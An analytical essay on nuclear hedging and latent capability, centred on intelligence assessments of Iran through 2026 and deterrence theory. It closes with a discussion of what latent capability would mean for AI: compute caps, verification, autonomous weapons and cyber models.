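Suppose an analyst thinks a state may be an abstainer, which wants no nuclear weapons, a hedger, which is keeping the option open without having decided, or a pursuer, which has decided to build them. The analyst starts with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The state then builds far more enrichment capacity than its power stations need. An abstainer would do this with probability 0.1, perhaps out of national pride or bad planning. A hedger and a pursuer would each do it with probability 0.8.

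The analyst applies Bayes' rule by multiplying each starting probability by the probability of the evidence in that case, then scaling the results to add up to one. The table also includes a later sign that a hedger would rarely show. All the numbers are invented.

| | Abstainer | Hedger | Pursuer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Probability of surplus enrichment | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
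| After surplus enrichment | 0.11 | 0.71 | 0.18 |
| Probability of the later sign | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| After both | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.74 |

The surplus enrichment is strong evidence that the state is not an abstainer. It also raises the probability of a pursuer from 0.10 to 0.18, which a worried government could easily take as evidence of a decision. But the probability of a hedger rises in the same proportion, so a hedger is still four times as likely as a pursuer. More evidence of the same kind, such as another hall of centrifuges, would not change that ratio. Even if it ruled out an abstainer, the probability of a pursuer would only reach 0.2.

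Such evidence also cannot settle an argument between analysts who start from different views. A colleague who begins with probabilities of 0.1 for the hedger and 0.4 for the pursuer moves to 0.18 and 0.71 after seeing the same enrichment. The two analysts now agree that the state is probably not an abstainer, but they disagree as much as before about whether it is a hedger or a pursuer. This may partly explain why American and Israeli officials have watched the same Iranian plants for years and reached different conclusions.

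To tell a hedger from a pursuer, the analyst needs to see something a hedger would avoid. The later sign changes the odds from four to one in favour of the hedger to three to one in favour of the pursuer.

In a nuclear program, signs that a state has decided to build a weapon include enriching uranium to 90 percent, secretly diverting it from inspected sites, and casting it into a core. These signs appear late, when the state may already have weapon-grade material or be only days from it. Warhead research can start years earlier, but it is weaker evidence of a decision because some hedgers, such as Sweden, have done it too.

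Failing to see the later sign is also evidence, provided that outsiders would probably have seen it. If an analyst looks for it and finds nothing, the odds that the state is a hedger rather than a pursuer rise from 4 to 1 to 9.5 to 1. If inspectors have left and outsiders would catch only a sixth of the signs they would have caught before, finding nothing raises the odds to only 4.4 to 1.

The weakest number in the example is the hedger's 0.8. Al-Monitor (2026) points out that no other country has enriched uranium as far as Iran has without eventually producing nuclear weapons. If hedgers seldom go that far, their probability might be 0.2, which would make a hedger and a pursuer equally likely. The objection is reasonable, but most of those other countries had already decided to build a bomb when they began enriching to high levels, so their records are a poor guide to how hedgers behave.

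### American assessments of Iran in 2025 and 2026

In March 2025 American intelligence agencies assessed that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that Ali Khamenei, the supreme leader, had not reauthorised the weapons program he suspended in 2003. According to CBS News, they added that "pressure has probably built on him to do so" and that a decades-old taboo on discussing nuclear weapons in public was eroding. The agencies treated the weapons program separately from Iran's declared enrichment, as they had in their 2007 estimate.

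The statement about building concerns physical work, and the one about authorisation concerns an order, which would be secret if it existed. Only the remark about pressure bears on what Khamenei might do later. Neither a leader who had ruled out the bomb for good nor one waiting for the right moment would have given the order. Mint's *US-Iran war* relays a New York Times report that many American officials thought Khamenei's reluctance was genuine.

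When reporters asked President Trump about the assessment in June 2025, he said that Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, was wrong. Iran International, citing CBS, reported that CIA director John Ratcliffe compared Iran to a football team that had fought its way to the one-yard line and wanted a touchdown. The comparison treats closeness to a weapon as evidence of intent to build one, but a hedging state also tries to get that close and then stops.

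The United States and Israel began a second war against Iran on 28 February 2026. Trump told congressional leaders on 4 March that Iran would have had a nuclear weapon if the United States and Israel had not attacked within two weeks, according to Time (2026). Later that month, the intelligence agencies and Gabbard described Iran's behaviour before the war in several different ways.

| Version | What it said about rebuilding |
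|---|---|
| Published threat assessment | Iran "was intending to try to recover" from the damage to its nuclear infrastructure |
| Written testimony to the Senate committee, 18 March | Iran had made "no efforts" to rebuild enrichment since the strikes of June 2025 |
| Spoken testimony to the same committee | Iran "was trying to recover" from the damage |
| Answer to a senator at that hearing | Iran had made no effort to rebuild, but had kept the intention to |
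| Spoken testimony to the House committee, 19 March | Iran was trying to recover, and "maintained the intention to rebuild" enrichment |

The published assessment, ODNI (2026), is compatible with the written testimony in ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), since a government can intend to rebuild without having started. The testimony's phrase "no efforts" is harder to reconcile with Gabbard's spoken claim that Iran was trying to recover, in *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI* (2026), unless she meant repairs to something other than enrichment. Roll Call's *Threats hearing leaves unanswered questions on Iran war* (2026) describes the written and spoken statements as contradictory. Gabbard said she had not had time to read out the full text, according to AFP's *Iran was not rebuilding nuclear enrichment, US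 intelligence finds* (2026). She spoke of an intention again the next day, in *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI* (2026).

None of these versions includes a decision to build a weapon. The intention was to restore enrichment, which a hedger would want as much as a pursuer. Ratcliffe testified that Iran had not planned to give up its enriched uranium in the talks before the war, according to Al-Monitor's *Gabbard* (2026), but a hedger would also want to keep it. Ynet's *Pentagon* reports that the Pentagon's 2026 strategy describes Iran's leaders as not ruling out another attempt at nuclear weapons, which is true of any hedger by definition. According to the written testimony, the agencies were still watching for early signs of where Iran's leaders would stand on authorising a weapons program, which suggests that the agencies knew of no authorisation.

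Jon Ossoff, a Democratic senator, asked Gabbard whether the agencies had found the "imminent nuclear threat" the White House had cited as a reason for the war. She replied that only the president could determine what was imminent. Ossoff accused her of evading the question, according to the transcript in his office's *Sen. Ossoff Presses Director of National Intelligence on Imminent Threat*. A president has to judge how much risk to accept, but whether Iran could have had a weapon within two weeks is a factual question for intelligence agencies, and they estimated that it would take much longer.

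Israel killed Ali Khamenei at the start of the war, and his son Mojtaba succeeded him. By July 2026 the American agencies judged Mojtaba much more interested in a weapon than his father had been. Mint reports that most of their information about his views came from before the war, so it predated the event most likely to have changed them. The agencies also believed that Iran had made no significant move to restart its nuclear program.

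Iran had moved some centrifuges to a deeply buried site that Americans call Pickaxe Mountain. According to Avaz's *Američke obavještajne službe tvrde*, American officials thought Iran was mainly trying to keep the equipment out of reach of American bombs. The move could also have been a first step towards rebuilding. Satellite images in Bermudez's *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (2026) show more construction at the site in 2026 than at any earlier time. A hedger whose plants had just been bombed would have good reason both to move centrifuges there and to expand the site.

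### Is there always a decision to find?

The three hypotheses assume that a state either has decided or has not. The political scientist Itty Abraham questions this in *The Ambivalence of Nuclear Histories* (2006). Historians tend to start from a country's first nuclear test and look back for the decision that led to it. Abraham argues that nuclear programs could serve several purposes at once, and that their meaning was often unsettled. If so, intent may form gradually, as scientists, officials and leaders each take steps that make the next one easier. India before its 1974 test may be an example, if its scientists were already working on components months before Indira Gandhi approved the final preparations.

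Jacques Hymans's work supports only part of this objection. In *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation* (2006), he argues that very few leaders are willing to choose the bomb, and that those who do combine fear of a rival with intense national pride. On this account there is a decision, and it depends heavily on who is in charge. But his later work on veto players implies that a leader's choice may achieve little until ministries and other institutions go along with it, which would make it hard to say when the state decided.

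If intent forms gradually, a government that waits for evidence of an order could wait too long. The eroding taboo that American agencies noticed in 2025 might be a better early sign than the order they had not found. Avaz reports that American officials think Mojtaba Khamenei lacks the absolute authority his father had, so a single order may also reveal less about Iran now. Still, someone has to tell a plant's operators to enrich to 90 percent, and inspectors with access could detect the enrichment even if no one in the government thought of it as the moment of decision.

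### Ambiguity as a choice

A state may keep others uncertain on purpose. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) shows that this can be an equilibrium, meaning that neither side could do better by changing only its own behaviour. In the model, a small power may or may not have acquired weapons and can create doubt by refusing inspections. A big power must then decide whether to attack without knowing whether the small power is armed. Doubt can partly substitute for weapons, which gives the small power less reason to acquire them.

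A simpler version shows why. Suppose the big power gains 1 by attacking an unarmed state and loses 4 by attacking an armed one. If p is the probability that the state is armed, the expected value of an attack is

(1 − p) − 4p = 1 − 5p

which is negative once p is above 0.2. An unarmed state that admits inspectors reveals that p is zero, and the big power attacks. If it refuses, and more than one in five of the states that refuse are armed, the big power does better to leave them all alone.

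This result holds only if the big power has no other way to find out whether the state is armed and expects to lose by attacking an armed state. If it thinks it can destroy a program before the weapons are ready, greater suspicion may make it more likely to attack. Armed states also need some reason to refuse inspections, such as the penalties for breaking a treaty. If they all preferred to display their weapons, a refusal would show that a state was unarmed.

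The model concerns whether a small power has weapons, which the small power itself knows, so it fits Israel, or Iraq before 2003, better than an undecided hedger. But similar reasoning applies to signs of intent. A pursuer that fears attack has good reason to behave like a hedger for as long as it can, while a hedger that wants leverage has good reason to appear close to having a bomb. The equal probabilities of 0.8 in the worked example could then result from the choices of both kinds of state, in which case better satellites would not make the probabilities differ.

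### Distance, triggers and warning time

Even without knowing what a state's leader will choose, analysts can estimate how far the state is from a weapon, what might lead it to decide, and how much warning others would get.

How far a state is from a bomb depends on physical things such as uranium and centrifuges. In June 2025 General Michael Kurilla, the American commander for the Middle East, testified that Iran could make enough weapon-grade uranium for one simple bomb in a week and for ten in three weeks. American intelligence agencies thought Iran would need about three to six months to produce the uranium and build a weapon. After the strikes that month, they raised their estimate to between nine months and a year, and had not changed it by May 2026, according to *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say*, a Reuters report in Mahoning Matters.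 David Albright, a former inspector, told Reuters that Israel's killing of Iranian scientists had made it much less certain that Iran could build a working bomb.

These estimates apply only if the state decides to proceed. ODNI similarly wrote that Iran could have used its space-launch technology to develop an intercontinental missile by 2035 "should Tehran decide to do so". Readers who ignore that condition mistake an estimate of capability for a prediction.

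ODNI lists as triggers a more dangerous region, weaker norms against such weapons, doubts about allies' promises, and less fear of punishment. American officials named more specific triggers for Iran in June 2025. According to Iran International, they told The New York Times that Iran had not decided to build a bomb but could race towards one if the United States struck its buried enrichment plant at Fordow or if someone assassinated Khamenei. The United States bombed Fordow within days, and Israel killed Khamenei eight months later. More than a year after the Fordow strike, the agencies still saw no significant move to restart the program.

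This does not quite refute the officials, who said only that Iran "could" race for a bomb, and the strikes that might have motivated Iran to build one also destroyed much of what it needed. A forecast with numbers would be easier to check. For example, an analyst might put the chance of an attack in the next year at 10 percent, and the chance that the state decides to build a bomb at 50 percent if it is attacked and 2 percent if it is not. The overall chance that it decides to build one is then 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.02, or about 7 percent. If an attack comes, the analyst's estimate rises to 50 percent. Over many such forecasts, others can see whether the estimates were too high or too low.

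Warning time is the time left on the path when outsiders first detect a breakout. It sets the response window, which is how long other states have to act before the breakout becomes decisive. Before June 2025 Iran was three to six months from a weapon, but inspectors visited its declared plants almost daily and would probably have noticed enrichment to 90 percent within days, leaving most of those months for a response. If Iran now needed nine months but outsiders took eight to notice, they would have one month to respond.

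The strikes may therefore have delayed an Iranian weapon but also reduced the warning before Iran has one. iDNES.cz's *Írán se děsí jaderného úderu USA* reports that the IAEA has never been inside Pickaxe Mountain and that satellite images cannot show whether it holds centrifuges or enriched uranium.

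## Does hedging protect a state or invite attack?

A hedging state hopes that its ability to build a bomb will make others treat it more carefully, but that ability also gives them a reason to stop it before it builds one. Political scientists have tried to establish which effect is stronger, first by comparing many countries and more recently by studying Iran, which Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025 while it was at the nuclear threshold.

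### How an unbuilt weapon might deter

The fullest case for hedging is Matthew Fuhrmann's *Influence Without Arms* (2024). Fuhrmann describes three ways a state without a bomb could influence others. In "deterrence by proliferation", it threatens to build nuclear weapons if others attack or mistreat it. In "deterrence by delayed attack", it threatens to build them and then use them on the attacker. "Deterrence by doubt" works only for a state so close to a bomb that others cannot be sure it doesn't already have one.

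Some governments have made such threats openly. In 1977 a Yugoslav general warned that his country would arm itself with nuclear weapons if anyone attacked it, according to *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, the first chapter of Fuhrmann's book. In the early 2000s North Korean officials showed American visitors a jar of plutonium and told them they had seen the country's deterrent. Fuhrmann also found officials in Brazil, Japan and Spain who believed that the capability alone gave them influence. Their belief is weak evidence that it did, because officials who have paid for a reprocessing plant have a motive to believe it is useful.

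A threat to build a bomb later is weaker than a threat to use one now. The attacker may win the war or destroy the plants before the bomb is built. It may also care less about a danger two years away, when another government may be in power. The hedger would probably face sanctions for carrying out the threat, and it could do so only once. The threat could also provoke a preventive attack. Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps counted 18 cases between 1942 and 2000 in which a government seriously considered attacking an adversary's nuclear plants.

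Fuhrmann therefore thinks latency deters only if the state has an enrichment or reprocessing plant that others know about and the stakes are high enough to make its threat believable. An active plant also makes other governments more aware of the danger. In the early 1980s Argentina and Belgium were about equally far from a bomb, but other governments worried only about Argentina, which was working on enrichment.

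Deterrence by proliferation also requires the state to show restraint. In *U.S. Allies and Adversaries Are Attempting Nuclear Deterrence without Weapons*, Fuhrmann (2025) says a restrained program can still explore the nuclear option to some extent. He calls a program unrestrained when the leaders have decided to build the bomb, have made it a high priority with broad support at home, and do not intend to turn back.

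### Comparing many countries

Early statistical studies disagreed. Fuhrmann and Tkach found in 2015 that latent states were less likely to become targets in military disputes. In 2017 Mehta and Whitlark used a different research design to study how enrichment and reprocessing plants affect a state's security and bargaining power. They found no significant link between latency and being the target of a violent dispute, and concluded that latency "by itself provides few security benefits".

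Fuhrmann's later work may reconcile these results. If latency helps restrained states and harms others, its average effect could be near zero. To test this with his data on enrichment and reprocessing plants, he compared the United Nations votes of pairs of rival states between 1946 and 2010. Similarity in voting is a standard measure of agreement on foreign policy.

The method, difference-in-differences, compares changes instead of levels. When one of two rivals acquired a plant, Fuhrmann measured how much agreement between their votes changed afterwards and compared this with the change in similar pairs without a new plant. Agreement rose by 8 to 12 percent over at least the first six years when the new latent state showed restraint, and fell by 10 to 32 percent when it was racing to build a bomb.

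Another chapter, *Reaping Rewards*, also covers fatal military disputes, international crises and American troop deployments. Fuhrmann reports that restrained latent states had fewer crises, and that those allied with the United States eventually received more American troops. States that raced for a bomb deterred conflict less reliably and ran a significant risk of preventive attack.

UN votes are only indirect evidence of whether anyone will bomb a hedger, which is its main concern. The difference between restrained and unrestrained states may also partly reflect reverse causation. A government is more likely to race for a bomb when relations with a rival are getting worse, so some of the 10 to 32 percent could be a cause of the race rather than a result.

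Fuhrmann also acknowledges that he classified programs by what the latent state was doing, although deterrence depends on what its adversaries believe. Officials in the same government often disagree about what another state is doing. Fuhrmann had planned a mostly statistical book but ended up treating the statistics as secondary to his case studies.

### Bargaining power in the middle

In *Leveraging Latency* (2023), the political scientist Tristan Volpe argues that getting closer to a bomb can weaken a state's bargaining position. Volpe mainly studies compellence, the use of threats to extract concessions. To succeed, the state must convince the other side that it will build a bomb if it gets nothing and stop if it gets what it wants. As its capability grows, the threat becomes easier to believe, but the promise to stop becomes harder to believe. Volpe places the "sweet spot" at the ability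 to produce fissile material.

A simple calculation shows why. Let t be the probability that the state builds a bomb if others refuse its demand, and b the probability that it builds one even if they agree. A concession lowers the chance of a bomb by t − b, so this difference limits how much is worth conceding. The numbers below are invented.

| Capability | Builds if refused (t) | Builds anyway (b) | What a concession buys (t − b) |
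|---|---|---|---|
| Research reactor only | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Can produce fissile material | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Nearly finished | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.15 |

The nearly finished state makes the most believable threat but has less to sell than the one in the middle.

Fuhrmann disagrees with part of this. He thinks a shorter path to the bomb deters better because the attacker has less time to escape punishment, but he accepts that the state must still reassure others.

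A government considering an attack on a hedger has to compare how likely the hedger is to build a nuclear weapon if attacked with how likely it is to build one if left alone. The hedger's threat to build one in response deters only if the government thinks an attack would make a weapon more likely. If it thinks the hedger will probably build one anyway, and that an attack would set the hedger back, the threat doesn't deter and the program becomes a reason to attack.

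### Iran from October 2023

*What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability* tests these ideas on Iran from October 2023, when Hamas attacked Israel, to January 2025. Its author, Eric Brewer, formerly worked on counterproliferation at the US National Security Council. He relies on public statements, press reports and conversations with American, European and Middle Eastern officials, so his claims about what Iran's leaders were thinking are inferences.

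According to Brewer, Iran wanted its nuclear program to discourage diplomatic pressure, such as censure by the IAEA's board, to make the United States and Israel hesitate to punish Iran for the armed groups it supported, and to deter attacks on important sites in Iran.

For about six months, Iran's hedging seemed to be working. Iran-backed militias attacked American forces 19 times in ten days before the United States struck back in late October 2023, and had attacked them more than 170 times by early February 2024. The United States also opposed censuring Iran at the IAEA in November and March, partly because it feared Iran would respond by expanding its program. Iran had meanwhile resumed a faster rate of producing uranium enriched to 60 percent. In January the head of its atomic energy organisation, Mohammad Eslami, said on television that Iran had already achieved deterrence without breaking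 any rules.

Washington had other reasons to hold back, since it wanted to prevent a regional war and needed time to move forces into place. Brewer therefore calls the United States an "easy target" for this kind of deterrence. Its restraint ended when a militia killed three American service members on 28 January. The United States hit 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and Iran made the militias there stop. Around the same time, Iran diluted a little of its uranium enriched to 60 percent.

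On 1 April Israel bombed Iran's consulate in Syria. Iran fired more than 300 missiles and drones at Israel on 13 April, its first direct attack on the country. While Iran waited for Israel to respond, the officer in charge of protecting Iran's nuclear sites warned that an Israeli attack on them could make Iran rethink its nuclear doctrine. Rethinking the doctrine meant dropping Khamenei's religious ban on nuclear weapons. Iranian officials had often threatened to expand the nuclear program, but until this conflict they had not threatened to build a bomb.

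Israel's reply on 19 April destroyed air-defence equipment that guarded a nuclear site but did not hit the site. Iranian officials may have concluded that the threat had worked.

Iran's other defences then failed. In June the IAEA board censured Iran for the first time since 2022, because the Europeans pushed for it and Washington chose not to split with them. By the end of September Israel had killed Hamas's political leader in Tehran, Hezbollah's leader in Lebanon, and most of Hezbollah's commanders, and had destroyed about two-thirds of Hezbollah's rockets and missiles. Iran fired around 180 ballistic missiles at Israel on 1 October but did little damage. On 26 October Israel destroyed Iran's best air-defence systems and twelve mixers used to make solid missile fuel.

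Iran was in more danger that October than in April, yet its officials made hardly any nuclear threats. Eslami now stressed that leaving the NPT would take a vote in parliament and ninety days' notice. Brewer infers that Iran's leaders had come to see such threats as an invitation to attack. This is plausible, but Iran had also elected a more moderate president that summer, and he may have wanted a calmer tone anyway.

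In private, Iran was moving closer to a bomb. From about March 2024, American and Israeli intelligence detected computer modelling, explosives work and metallurgical research useful for a weapon. By July, the American agencies had dropped their standard statement that Iran was not doing the key work for a testable device. Late that year or early in 2025, Iran reportedly began exploring a crude device it could build more quickly. American officials still saw no sign that Iran had decided to build one. Brewer says this work became a key factor in Israel's decision to attack in June 2025.

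Israel considered striking Iran's nuclear sites in October 2024 but did not. Brewer thinks American opposition explains this better than fear of an Iranian bomb does, since Israel attacked once a different president let it. But the previous administration may have opposed a strike partly because it could lead Iran to leave the NPT or build a bomb. If so, Iran's latency still affected Israel's decision indirectly, through its influence on American policy.

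### Did Iran meet the conditions?

Brewer argues that Iran met all of Fuhrmann's conditions. It could produce fissile material, the stakes were very high, and neither American nor Israeli intelligence believed that Khamenei had approved a weapon. According to the theory, deterrence should have had a good chance of working.

Fuhrmann judged the case differently in April 2025, two months before the strikes. He wrote that some American and Israeli officials thought Iran was determined to get the bomb, and that this belief ruled out deterrence by proliferation and increased calls for an attack. He thought Iran might still deter by delayed attack or by doubt if it could convince attackers that enough centrifuges and uranium would survive a first strike.

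Brewer judges restraint by what Iran had decided, while Fuhrmann judges it by what Iran's enemies believed. The June 2025 attack on Iran counts against the theory by Brewer's measure, but the theory partly predicted it by Fuhrmann's. Fuhrmann is probably right that beliefs are what matter in a crisis, but his statistical results are based on states' conduct. A hedging state also cannot easily tell whether its enemies believe it is showing restraint, and their beliefs may change while its program stays the same.

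Iran's experience fits Volpe's argument fairly well. As the program advanced, Iran's threats to build a bomb became more believable and its assurances that it wouldn't became less so, especially after foreign intelligence discovered the secret work. The United States also demanded stricter limits and more openness in any new deal. Iran's leaders could not accept those terms politically, so the added capability did not bring more concessions. By June 2025, Israel seems to have thought that attacking was less likely than waiting to lead to an Iranian bomb.

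### Iran's other policies, Japan, and the 2015 deal

The most obvious reply is that Israel attacked Iran because of Iran's actions in the region. *The Stunning Failure of Iranian Deterrence*, a *Foreign Affairs* article reposted on QOSHE, argues that by arming Hezbollah, backing Hamas and directing Houthi attacks on shipping, Iran united enemies who would otherwise have stayed divided. Brewer agrees that Israel became much more willing to take risks after October 2023.

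Iran's regional policies help explain why Israel was ready to attack, but not why it targeted enrichment plants and nuclear scientists, so the nuclear program was clearly more than a pretext. The two causes are also connected, because Iran had relied on Hezbollah and its own missiles to protect the nuclear sites. It needed that protection because even a state that can build a bomb within months is exposed during those months. Once Israel had crippled both Hezbollah and the missiles, Iran's latent capability could not protect the sites.

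The war that began on 28 February 2026 is weaker evidence about latency, because Iran had little left to threaten with. Kelanic (2026) notes in *A security dilemma made worse* that the nuclear program was already in ruins and that Iran was negotiating and seemed willing to give up its uranium enriched to 60 percent. President Trump also cited Iran's missiles, its support for armed groups and its violence against protesters to justify the war.

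During that war, Iran found a better source of leverage than its nuclear program. It struck at least 13 countries and attacked enough merchant ships to choke off traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, the route for about a fifth of the world's oil. On 17 June Trump signed a memorandum that offered to end an American naval blockade, waive oil sanctions and release frozen assets if Iran reopened the strait and resumed nuclear talks. The deal collapsed about three weeks later. Still, by attacking shipping, Iran had obtained in under four months the kind of offer it had sought for years through its nuclear program. That program continued to cause it trouble, and in September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council.

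Japan has far more fissile material than Iran, and no one has attacked it. Fuhrmann considers it one of the states best placed to benefit from latency, because it has the plants to make fissile material and nobody thinks it is racing to build a bomb. As vice president, Joe Biden invoked Japan's capability on its behalf, telling Xi Jinping that Japan could go nuclear "virtually overnight" if China did not help restrain North Korea.

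Japan's case is good evidence that a large latent capability doesn't have to provoke an attack, but it doesn't do much to show that the capability protects Japan, since the American alliance would discourage an attack even if Japan had no plutonium. The alliance also limits how Japan can use its latency. Japan can use it to press the United States for more protection only while Washington dislikes the idea of a Japanese bomb, and Trump has at times endorsed the idea.

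Iran's nuclear program had once given it something to bargain with. In the 2015 deal, it accepted limits on enrichment in exchange for relief from sanctions. But many of those sanctions were a response to the program, so the deal mostly undid harm that hedging had caused. The relief lasted until the United States reimposed sanctions in 2018.

Kelanic reads Iran's later enrichment as an attempt to repeat the bargain. Iran arranged its centrifuges in three stages that ended at 60 percent, with no fourth stage to reach 90, and she takes this as a signal that it did not intend to build a weapon. Brewer cites contrary evidence that in November 2023 Iran went back to connecting some centrifuges in a way that made weapon grade easier to reach, and that in August 2024 an adviser to Khamenei said Iran was gaining experience with different machines and set-ups. A state trying to improve its bargaining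 position would want to send both messages, but Israel and the United States were free to act on the more alarming one.

Iran's failure shows that being close to a bomb is not enough to keep a state safe from stronger enemies determined to stop it. It does not show how often hedging fails, or whether Israel would have attacked an Iran that had never enriched uranium. Brewer finds that Iran became less secure as its capability grew, but in those fifteen months Iran also lost Hezbollah and its air defences, and Trump's election replaced an American president who opposed a strike on its nuclear sites. To separate these causes, researchers would need to compare Iran with a state that had similar enemies but no enrichment, or similar enrichment but no such enemies. Japan is the nearest example of the second, but it differs from Iran in almost every other way.

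### Hide or finish?

The *Foreign Affairs* article concludes more bluntly that Iran was too open. Under the 2015 deal, inspectors reported how many centrifuges stood in each hall and how much uranium Iran held. After the United States left the deal, Iran publicised its own advances, hoping to gain leverage. Its enemies therefore knew almost exactly what they had to destroy. According to the article, a state near the threshold is safer if it conceals so much that an attacker can never be sure of destroying the program, or if it secretly builds a weapon before anyone is ready to respond, as North Korea did.

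Others also expect future hedgers to draw the same lesson. In *Better-Than-Nothing Deals*, Dumbacher warns that the war could make hedging states less willing to accept inspections, and that Iran might follow North Korea's example. Kelanic thinks the attacks gave Iran's leaders a stronger reason to want the bomb.

Concealment is doubtful advice, though governments may well draw that lesson. Iran tried to hide its weapons-related research in 2024, but American and Israeli intelligence found it, and the discovery helped bring on the attack. Nearly all the states Narang classifies as hiders failed to get a bomb, and doubt about Iraq's weapons did not save Saddam Hussein in 2003. Concealment also conflicts with Fuhrmann's first condition, because a plant that nobody knows about cannot deter anyone.

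A hedging state that decides to build a bomb must pass through a period when it alarms others most but is still unarmed. Brewer thinks fear of discovery was one reason Iran never rushed to build one. He adds that the United States may find it harder to deter the next states in this way, since they could be its own allies. The United States has more ways to detect an ally's weapons work and put pressure on the ally, but using them carries greater risks.

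Secrecy has another drawback for a state that really is undecided. Without inspectors, the state loses its best evidence that it is not making weapon-grade uranium.

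## What would latent capability consist of in AI?

Nuclear latency is the ability to build a specific product, a nuclear weapon. AI has no single equivalent, so judging a state's AI latency requires first naming the capability it has stopped short of. Some rule must also restrict that capability, or the state is not holding back from anything. Diplomats and researchers have proposed limits on very large training runs and on autonomous weapons, and AI for offensive cyber operations is another obvious candidate. A state could be close to one of these and far from another.

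### A training run above an agreed cap

Developers train an AI model by adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, until it performs well. They measure the computing this takes in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a chip carries out. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets out a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, though no such treaty is in force. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, used about three times that limit to train V3, a model near the state of the art in August 2025.

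To exceed the cap, a state would need AI chips, data centers, electricity, training data and engineers. Many states, or companies in them, already have these for commercial services and research. They would still need to run enough chips on one model for long enough. According to the draft treaty, 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips could carry out 10²² FLOP in about a week. At that rate, 1,600 would reach the cap in about a week, and the largest data centers have many times that number.

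By this standard, any country with one large AI data center is already latent, but far fewer would be under a higher cap. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a limit at roughly what a single American data center contributes to a current frontier training run. The United States and China control more than 90 percent of the world's AI data-center capacity, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, so few other states could get near that limit with their current hardware. Counts of latent nuclear states similarly vary depending on which plants qualify.

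Finke also expects AI to keep improving under a cap on computing, because developers will find better data and algorithms. A state that never exceeded the cap would therefore get closer to the kind of system the cap's negotiators had feared. It could also keep collecting chips. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a two-country pause in which the follower would need 12 months to catch up with the leader at the start, but less than six after two years of compliance.

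Outsiders could learn much about the hardware. Large data centers are conspicuous buildings with heavy power supplies, and inspectors could confirm the number and type of chips at a site, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests also using suppliers' records and checking each building's design, as the IAEA already does at nuclear plants, to rule out hidden rooms.

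Establishing what the chips are doing is harder, because the same chips can be used to answer customers' questions or train a new model. Both studies also warn that counting chips at large sites will become less useful if developers get better at training one model across many small sites. Even with good inspections, other governments might know a state's computing capacity fairly well and still be unsure how the state would use it, as they are with Japan's plutonium.

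### A weapon that attacks without human approval

No binding treaty specifically limits weapons that select and attack targets on their own. An expert group meeting under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons adopted a report on the subject by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. In November the convention's members agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to making it binding, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

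The proposed rules also differ. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Under that rule, a predictable system that autonomously shot down incoming missiles would be restricted but not banned. A state could therefore count as latent under the Red Cross's rule while openly violating a stricter one.

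Much of the technology in an autonomous weapon is ordinary. Farmers, delivery companies and engineers who inspect power lines use small drones with cameras, satellite navigation and software that recognises objects. Many armed forces already have remotely controlled armed drones. To turn these into an autonomous weapon, a state has to combine the parts, test the result in realistic conditions and let it fire without waiting for an operator. If a system already finds targets and fires once a person confirms them, removing the confirmation step may be a small technical change, though commanders may take longer to trust the system without it.

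Foreign intelligence services can photograph drones and watch exercises, but they usually cannot see whether the software waits for a human to approve a strike. Even an attack may not settle the question, since a drone strike looks much the same either way. CNA reports activists' claims that armed drones able to strike independently have already been used in a few conflicts. If those claims are right, some states have gone beyond latency without any event that outsiders agreed to treat as marking the change.

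### A general model adapted for cyber operations

Companies train general models on large amounts of code because customers want help writing software. Security teams also use these models to find flaws in their own systems before an attacker does. Someone who can find a flaw to repair it often knows much of what is needed to exploit it, so defensive and offensive work overlap, much as they did in Sweden's research on protection against nuclear attack.

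The remaining steps would be to train the model further for the task, connect it to suitable tools and authorise people to use it against real targets. Adapting an existing model usually takes far less computing than training a new one. The draft superintelligence treaty would ban further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ FLOP, whatever the purpose. A ban on offensive cyber models would need a separate rule that defined "offensive".

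Outsiders might see which general models a state has, whom its agencies hire and what its companies publish about their models' skills. They would probably see little of the adaptation. An attack would be better evidence, but investigators would still have to determine who carried it out and whether a model had done much of the work.

### Distinguishability and integration

Nearly every military technology has a civilian counterpart, so dual use alone cannot explain why states have limited some technologies by treaty and not others. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue that two attributes of a technology account for the difference.

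Distinguishability is how easily outsiders can tell military use of a technology from civilian use. Vaynman and Volpe judge it by the technology's physical features, whether its military and civilian versions develop along separate paths, how states deploy them, and how quickly a state could convert one into the other. When distinguishability is low, other states need more intrusive monitoring to detect cheating.

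Integration is how deeply a technology is part of both the civilian economy and the armed forces. Vaynman and Volpe judge it by the technology's range of uses and how cheaply people can adopt it. When integration is high, an inspector looking for one banned item may also learn about other weapons or valuable trade secrets.

The combination matters because low distinguishability requires closer inspection, which states refuse when integration is high. Vaynman and Volpe tested this on 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or weapon platforms since the industrial revolution. Some technologies changed category over time, so the test covered 29 cases.

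| Type of technology | Cases | Examples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish, few uses | 2 | Long-range rockets since 1970 | Information problems were minor, and states reached agreements |
| Hard to distinguish, few uses | 6 | Nuclear technology | Some agreements, with narrow terms or intrusive inspections |
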